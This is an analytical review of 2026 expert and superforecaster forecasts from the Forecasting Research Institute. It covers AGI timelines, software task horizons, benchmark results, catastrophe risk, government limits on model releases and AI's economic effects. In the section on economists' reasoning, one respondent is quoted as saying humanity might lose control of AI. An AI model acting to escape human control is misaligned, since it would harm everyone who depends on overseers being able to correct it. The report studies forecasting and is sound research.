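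The first wording had already spread. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* described experts as "putting 23% odds on rapid AI progress", and the ETC Journal website carried a copy of the uncorrected paper. The "23% chance" also remained in a copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong and in an automatic summary beneath the corrected announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger writing in December, used the corrected version.

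## The panel's 2026 forecasts of timelines and risk

By July 2026 LEAP had completed ten waves. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI that could do nearly all desk work to arrive around 2050, if it arrived this century. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. AI progress has already outpaced several of the panel's shorter-range forecasts, most clearly in mathematics.

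### The date for AGI

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that surpassed nearly every lawyer and programmer but fell short of good psychotherapists would not qualify, nor would one that a company kept for its own use. A footnote to FRI's summary instead describes the milestone as AI outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists who had that version in mind might have given different dates.

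FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year, assuming they do. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, if the panelists do agree, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80% and, on the same assumption, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047.

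Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and an even chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. This person's overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore makes the experts seem to expect AGI about seven years earlier than they do. This is only a rough guide to the panel's view, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

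The question will also resolve on a vote of the panel, which may no longer exist in 2050.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The 2026 answers imply a chance of more than 40% by 2050. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but superforecasters seem to consider AGI by mid-century much more likely than they did in 2022.

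Some forecasters outside the panel expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, raised its forecasts in November 2026 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Both forecasts could be right, because this milestone covers only one occupation, while FRI's covers all desk work. But anyone who accepts both has to explain why automating other desk work would take another two decades after AI had taken over AI research.

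### Changes of mind since 2025

FRI titled its Wave 8 post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the question it repeated from 2025 was about AI's impact on society by 2040, not when AGI will arrive. On Nate Silver's scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' increase was about twice as large and closed more than half of the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

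The same people answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. The rise was small, though. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% answered more than one level higher and 11% more than one level lower. Some of that movement is probably noise from people answering a vague question nine months apart.

### The length of software tasks

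METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time human experts need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the two usual versions of the measure. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts 80% success, which is shorter because the standard is stricter.

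FRI asked for forecasts of the 80% horizon at the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that experts and superforecasters expected by December, and all that the public expected, had therefore happened before the survey closed.

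Panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Its figure of up to 27 hours for public models is a 50% horizon on a new and harder set of tasks, so it can't be used to score forecasts of the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months after early May, it passed eight hours in early October and will be about 14 hours at the end of December. In October, Todd wrote that his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. Either figure would make the panel's forecasts for 2026 much too low, and the experts' date of 2030 for eight hours probably about three years too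 late.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

In Wave 5, published in February 2026, panelists estimated when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. FRI's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this kind of progress.

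Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), complaining that the post omitted a passage from FRI's full report. In that passage, FRI noted that many forecasters thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data, such as weather, sport and finance, but poor at geopolitics. Others thought the test's design favoured AI. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now answer, and FRI adjusts statistically for difficulty when comparing the two.

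Another objection was that FRI tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded.

The complaint is partly fair. FRI's post said the milestone's significance was "debated" but left out the reasons, which an official would need to judge the result. However, "bullish" was a reasonable word for the forecast itself, because a person can expect AI to pass a test soon and still think the test proves little.

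AI then improved faster than any group's median forecast had implied. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction websites, where Good Judgment had put the superforecasters' lead at almost 50% in February. These questions often concern one-off events, so the result weakens the objection that AI only does well where data is plentiful. FRI was still relying on the 2024 forecasts and planned to collect new ones in the autumn. The panel had been forecasting a win for AI, but FRI described the results as more consistent with parity.

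Metaculus compares people and AI systems on current questions. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were now close.

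These tests mostly cover ordinary questions about near-term events. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the tasks AI has yet to show it can do well, so human panels may keep a role in making these forecasts for longer.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The table compares some of the experts' median forecasts with what had happened by November 2026.

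| Question | Experts' median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 | Two solved, in September and November 2026 |

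The programming question came from Wave 4. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the median expert seemed to be "substantially underestimating" progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned its 33% score by solving five of only 15 problems, so each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points. According to a note under the post, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2's lead over earlier models as a group was smaller than its score suggests. Some forecasts were also much better than the median, with a quarter of superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

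The mathematical results were a bigger surprise. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In November came a proof, also found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Formal scoring may take longer, because FRI's rules require mathematicians to confirm the results.

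LEAP's summary of the written reasons panelists gave in its second wave shows how differently they judged the evidence. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Panelists who gave high probabilities mostly ignored how rarely anyone had solved these problems, or thought that AI would change that. Many correctly focused on Navier–Stokes but relied on progress by Google DeepMind, which turned out to be the wrong company. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance of success by 2030.

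Other forecasters did no better on this question. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this kind. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

On FrontierMath, though, another group had made a much more accurate forecast. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, predicted AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the best actual score was 40.7%. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, which he describes as more bullish than most. The typical LEAP panelist therefore expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the AI Digest group had expected for the end of 2025.

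Half of the AI Digest group expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That belief doesn't seem to explain the group's success, because members with later dates did about as well as those with earlier ones. A government looking for good forecasters of AI benchmarks therefore can't simply pick the people who expect the fastest progress. Some of the group's forecasts were also far off. For example, it expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

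### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it but by less, and that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thought a reader would have done well by assuming that anything the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

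Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. But they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

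Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the equivalent rise from 10% would be to 20%, not 12%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will underestimate progress on any test where scores start low.

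His ranking is informal, because he chose which forecasts to compare and did not calculate a common accuracy score for the groups. He had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had a stake in the result. Still, his finding that experts did better than superforecasters matches the AI results of the 2022 tournament.

Superforecasters may no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In Wave 4, FRI said that when the groups disagreed, experts usually expected more progress. But superforecasters gave the earlier median date for ForecastBench in Wave 5, and for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks in Wave 8. An official who assumes from Todd's ranking that superforecasters are the more cautious group could therefore be wrong about newer forecasts.

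### Catastrophes and smaller disasters

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, returned to the subject of the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians for the experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe, defined as in 2022:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
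| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

FRI describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is true for 2050 and 2100, but the risk for 2030 is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario.

Each of these figures assumes a particular scenario, so an overall forecast of AI risk also requires the probability of each scenario. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and treats everything else as slow would put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. With even odds between rapid and slow progress, the risk would be 6%. The panel's forecast that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" in 2030 is a forecast of votes, so it can't be used as the probability of rapid progress.

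In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

FRI also compared each person's estimate for AI with their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the medians were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, leaving about 5 percentage points for other causes. With slow progress, if an AI risk of 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. These calculations are rough because they combine medians from different questions, but they suggest that experts did not expect faster AI progress to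 prevent many other catastrophes, such as pandemics.

That split depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI threats as separate from AI. Two forecasters who expected the same nuclear war could therefore disagree about whether to attribute it to AI.

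FRI set a much lower bar for a "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2035. This implies an overall chance by 2035 of about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be either AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

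Despite its lower figure, the public was less optimistic about AI than experts and superforecasters were. In Wave 8, 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. People can expect few major accidents and still think that AI will make life worse.

The panel also forecast harms that would build up gradually. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 under slow AI progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, experts saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

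As in the study of biological risk, asking experts to assume one thing also changes what they assume about others. They forecast $25 billion in cybercrime losses in 2026 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. AI progress in 2029 can't cause fraud in 2026, so the experts presumably reasoned that if AI is very advanced by 2030, it must already be improving quickly. If so, a government couldn't prevent the whole difference by slowing AI down later.

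### Government restrictions on new models

In Wave 9, respondents also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not count because the question was about initial release and both models were already out. This decision follows the question's wording but excludes an event that many readers would call a government restriction on AI.

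FRI said it would watch whether government action on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met the criteria, and that case is closer. In October 2026, the legal publication Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that OpenAI had initially limited the model's release at the government's request. The limit applied from the start, as the question requires, but the government requested it rather than ordering it, and officially describes its framework for early access to models as voluntary. Lawfare argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. If FRI accepts that view, the event happened in the same year that the median expert surveyed gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2028.

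Panelists who expected late restrictions had argued that companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for government action. Those who expected early restrictions had cited Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. With GPT-5.6, a company held back at a government's request, so each side could cite the case as support.

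### The benefits of rapid progress

FRI designed Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, as a counterpart to the questions about risk. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Experts expected US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress.

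Many panelists doubted that new treatments would do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of them. They also doubted that better health and more wealth would make people more satisfied with their lives. People worldwide rated their lives 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however AI developed.

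Rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million, so the extra risk means at least 64 million expected deaths. Preventing 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases between 2050 and 2100 would save about 57 million lives. The 64 million is a minimum, and the 57 million leaves out every other disease and most of the expected gain in life expectancy, so the comparison doesn't show whether faster progress is worth the risk. The answer depends heavily on the catastrophe estimate, which FRI cannot score for accuracy.

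## The 2026 forecasts of AI's economic effects

LEAP asked about parts of the economy, such as AI investment and white-collar jobs. FRI ran a separate survey on how AI might affect growth, employment and inequality across the United States, with economists as its main experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median economist expects the economy to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, about half a percentage point more than most official and private forecasters project. Even if AI progress is rapid, the economists' median forecast for the late 2040s is only 3.5% a year.

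### The participants

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The paper usually combines the company staff and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts". Its authors work at FRI, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and three other universities. Open Philanthropy funded the study.

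About 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, a rate similar to that in the study of biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, describes the sample as "69 leading economists". "Leading" is generous, because only two of them came from the researchers' separate list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Another 43 worked on growth and technology, and 24 on AI. Still, 58% of the economists had at least 1,000 citations.

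The participating economists were more often European and less experienced than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to North Americans and to people with long careers, which changed some of the main results. Without the weights, the economists' median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress would be 58%, not 55%, and their median for growth would be 4%, not 3.5%. The researchers point out that both changes are small compared with the economists' uncertainty. But participation is now about 62%, so the weights account for three of the seven percentage points by which the economists expect it to fall in that scenario.

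### Growth, work and wealth

The table gives median forecasts for around 2050. "Overall" means participants allowed for every pace of AI progress they thought possible. "Rapid" means they assumed FRI's rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Annual growth, overall | Annual growth, rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid | Wealth held by richest 10%, rapid |
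|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% | 80% |

For 2025 to 2029, every group's overall median for growth was 2.4% or 2.5%. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' 2.5% with nine other forecasts. Eight of them, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the International Monetary Fund, fall between 1.9% and 2.1%. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. The economy had grown by 2.4% a year over the previous five years, so the economists expect growth to hold steady, while most official forecasters expect it to slow. AI seems to explain the difference, because the economists' median under slow AI progress was 2%, in line with most official projections.

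The paper's abstract gives a forecast that growth would rise to "around 4%" under rapid progress. That is the median for economists and AI experts combined, but the two groups' forecasts differ widely.

Because small differences in growth add up, the economists' forecasts imply an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion implied by their overall forecasts. The median household would gain much less, with an expected income of $100,000 under rapid progress, 7% more than the roughly $93,000 expected overall. The economists also expected workers' share of output to be 45% instead of 50%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the richest tenth of households last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939.

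### The 14% chance of rapid progress

On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16%, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%.

Participants imagined a panel of experts voting at the end of 2030 on which scenario best matched the world, and gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. This avoided the main fault of LEAP's version, which had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario. The 14% is therefore a probability, though of a scenario winning the vote rather than of it occurring.

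This figure can't be compared directly with LEAP's 23%, which is an expected share of the votes. Participants also saw early LEAP results before answering, including an average of 47.9% for "moderate". The economists' average probability for "moderate" was 47.4%, so some may have copied the LEAP average, even though it came from a different question.

In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the survey. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study. Opinion may have shifted, since LEAP's answers all came at the end of the main study's five months, or the two samples may have differed. Assuming rapid progress, the two groups of economists gave similar median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029, 3% in LEAP and 3.3% in the main study.

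### Ten million lost jobs

The paper's best-known figure is that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. Nobody in the survey forecast that number. The authors calculated it from the economists' medians for labour force participation:

1. Under rapid progress, participation falls from 62% to 55%, or 7 points.
2. Under slow progress, it falls to 59.2%, or 2.8 points. The authors attribute this part to ageing and other causes unrelated to AI.
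3. The remaining 4.2 points are the effect of AI. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is 11 million people, which the authors round down to 10 million.

The second step is the weakest. The CBO, which also takes ageing into account, expects participation to be about 62% in the late 2040s, almost the same as today. If the CBO is right about the trend without much AI, AI would account for nearly all of the fall to 55%, and the same arithmetic would give about 19 million people. The economists may be more pessimistic than the CBO about ageing, or may expect even slow AI progress to push people out of work.

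The same calculation gives about 15 million for the AI experts, 12 million for the superforecasters and 5 million for the public.

"Lost jobs" is also imprecise. Some of these people would have left work by choice, and a few economists expected AI to make society so rich that many would prefer leisure. People who lose a job and keep looking for another still count in the labour force. Economists expected unemployment in 2050 to be 6% under rapid progress and 5% under slow progress, and including this difference would raise the fall in employment to about 12 million.

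Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. Ten superforecasters expected growth of at least 5% a year up to 2030 under rapid progress, and their median for participation in 2050 was 30%, compared with 59% among the other 22. By combining the economists' full ranges, the researchers found a roughly one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid. A budget office planning for 55% would be badly unprepared for participation that low.

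### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

People may disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how AI will develop, or about how the same AI would affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the dispute was mainly about AI itself. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance of the forecasts into four parts. FRI had done a similar analysis for LEAP with two parts.

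They began with each person's range of outcomes, both overall and under rapid progress. From these and the person's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They then combined everyone's forecasts and measured how much of the total spread came from each source. The results for economists were:

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
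|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy, given the pace of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy, given the pace of AI | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in both columns is individual uncertainty. The disagreement is almost entirely about the economy, by 16.1 to 0.3 for growth.

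The 0.3% doesn't mean that the economists agreed about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. In this method, disagreement about the pace of AI contributes

(difference in expected growth between scenarios)² × variance of the forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress.

If forecasters think that rapid progress would hardly affect growth, even strong disagreement about AI adds almost nothing to the spread of their growth forecasts. In the paper's worked example, two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% with rapid progress, and 2% and 2.4% without it. They put the chance of rapid progress at 40% and 10%. Disagreement about AI then makes up 11% of the total spread and disagreement about the economy 3%, so Cunningham would be right about those two forecasters. The real economists' answers imply that growth would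 differ by only about one percentage point between the scenarios. The finding therefore follows partly from their belief that AI's effects will be modest.

The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because the survey did not ask for full ranges under either, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is likelier as disagreement about the economy. This probably matters little for growth up to 2030. The economists' medians for the two scenarios were 2% and 2.6%, a difference of 0.6 points. If the weight they put on "slow" had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, disagreement over the two scenarios would contribute a variance of (0.6 × 0.35)², or about 0.04. The total variance is 2.2, so about 2 of the 16.1 points would move from the economy to AI, and the economy would still be the larger source of disagreement.

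The 2050 results are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may picture very different AI in 2050, and the method counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy. The paper acknowledges a related problem, that people may have imagined different abilities under the same label, but suggests the effect was limited because the written explanations were fairly consistent. It also acknowledges that the sample may have missed the people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations, whose views are a large part of the dispute Cunningham described.

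### Why economists expected modest effects

Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by the time it takes to put a new technology to use. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, because businesses had to reorganise around them. Shortages of power, chips and data centres could also slow AI down. Others expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to cancel out part of the gain from AI. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

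A few respondents thought very capable AI could reduce growth by causing unrest or war, or by leading large numbers of people to stop working. One economist wrote that humanity might lose control of AI and that growth could fall to zero as a result.

The participants with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these factors. The paper also cites researchers outside the survey who go much further. Work by Tom Davidson discusses growth of around 30% a year, and a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

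The authors caution that the survey displayed a chart of past values beside each question, which may have drawn participants towards the historical trend. Every participant saw the chart, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Some answers also fit poorly with the scenario participants were supposed to assume. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and does the work of paralegals and bookkeepers. Yet economists expected business and analytical jobs to employ 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same as today, while industrial and trade jobs fell from 13% to 8%. This is stranger because people whose written explanations departed from the scenario usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Economists may have expected office workers to move into new kinds of office work, but some may not have taken the scenario literally.

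The growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are less cautious than they look. The period they cover ends at the start of 2030, almost a year before the date the scenarios describe. If growth stayed at 2.4% for the first three years, it would have to average nearly 4.7% in the last two to reach the 3.3% average that the economists forecast under rapid progress.

Early data have not settled the argument. One study cited in the paper found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but no strong link to whether the workers' employers had adopted AI. Todd's review found that forecasters' cautious predictions have so far been more accurate about the economy than about AI itself.

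### Support for six policies

Participants judged six policies, each with its own source of funding. The table shows the share of each group that wanted the government to adopt each policy with at most minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers displaced by automation | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64% |
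| "Manhattan Project" for AI, about $120 billion a year | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on electricity used for large-scale AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed government job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

All four groups liked retraining best. They disagreed most about the job guarantee, which the public supported about four times as often as economists did. Support for a government push to speed up AI was highest among economists and lowest among superforecasters.

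These preferences do not simply follow from the forecasts. Economists liked the job guarantee least, even though they expected it to raise participation in 2030 more than any other policy, by 1 percentage point overall and by 2 points under rapid progress. Many thought it would create unproductive work. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but most supported it, some because it would protect people who lose their jobs. They expected retraining to add 0.1 points to annual growth and 0.5 points to participation, and a basic income to cut participation by 2 points.

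The funding may have affected the answers about the job guarantee, since an economist could support guaranteed jobs in principle and still reject this version. The guarantee came with a 0.5% sales tax, which would raise about $86 billion a year, judging by the paper's figures for the AI project. Employing the extra 2% of adults whom economists expected to join the labour force under rapid progress would cost almost twice that in wages alone, at $15 an hour for full-time work.

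The survey measured support without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, so the 13.7% doesn't show what economists would want if millions of people had left the workforce. Several doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid automation, and some participants thought a basic income would then become inevitable.

Participants also estimated the chance that the United States would adopt each policy by the end of 2026. The economists' median estimates ranged from 0.4% for a basic income to 15% for the AI project, with 10% for retraining. Superforecasters gave lower chances for all six policies, including 3.5% for retraining. These forecasts, along with others on inflation, unemployment and growth in 2026, will be among the first from the study that FRI can score.

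### Publication by the Chicago Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago issued the study as a working paper in 2026. Ezra Karger, one of the study's two lead authors, works at both the bank and FRI. The study also appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

Neither series makes the forecasts official. According to the bank's page for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), working papers "are not edited" and do not necessarily reflect the views of the bank or the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve's growth projection is one of the eight that fall below the economists' median. It would therefore be wrong to say that the Fed expects AI to eliminate 10 million jobs. Publication does show that a central bank's economist was willing to put his name to the work, and it gives officials a document to cite.

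The paper records one contact with a budget office, a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) held by March 2026. The acknowledgements list attendees who gave feedback, but this doesn't show that the CBO used the forecasts. The CBO's February 2026 projections, which the paper uses for comparison, have slower growth and higher labor force participation than the economists expected.

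## Why superforecasters and experts disagreed

In 2022, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how likely it was to wipe out humanity. They now nearly agree about progress, mostly because superforecasters changed their minds. Their disagreement about risk persisted through a study that FRI designed to explain it. That disagreement probably comes from broader assumptions about how the world changes and from who joins each group.

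### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, FRI paid 22 people with opposing views of AI risk to work out why they disagreed. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

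The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the XPT, all of them had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had stood out for their reasoning. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because FRI picked people for their disagreement, the two groups don't represent superforecasters and experts in general.

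The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

FRI tried to fix the faults that participants had found in the XPT. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The sceptics read a set of texts on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could list the other's main arguments well.

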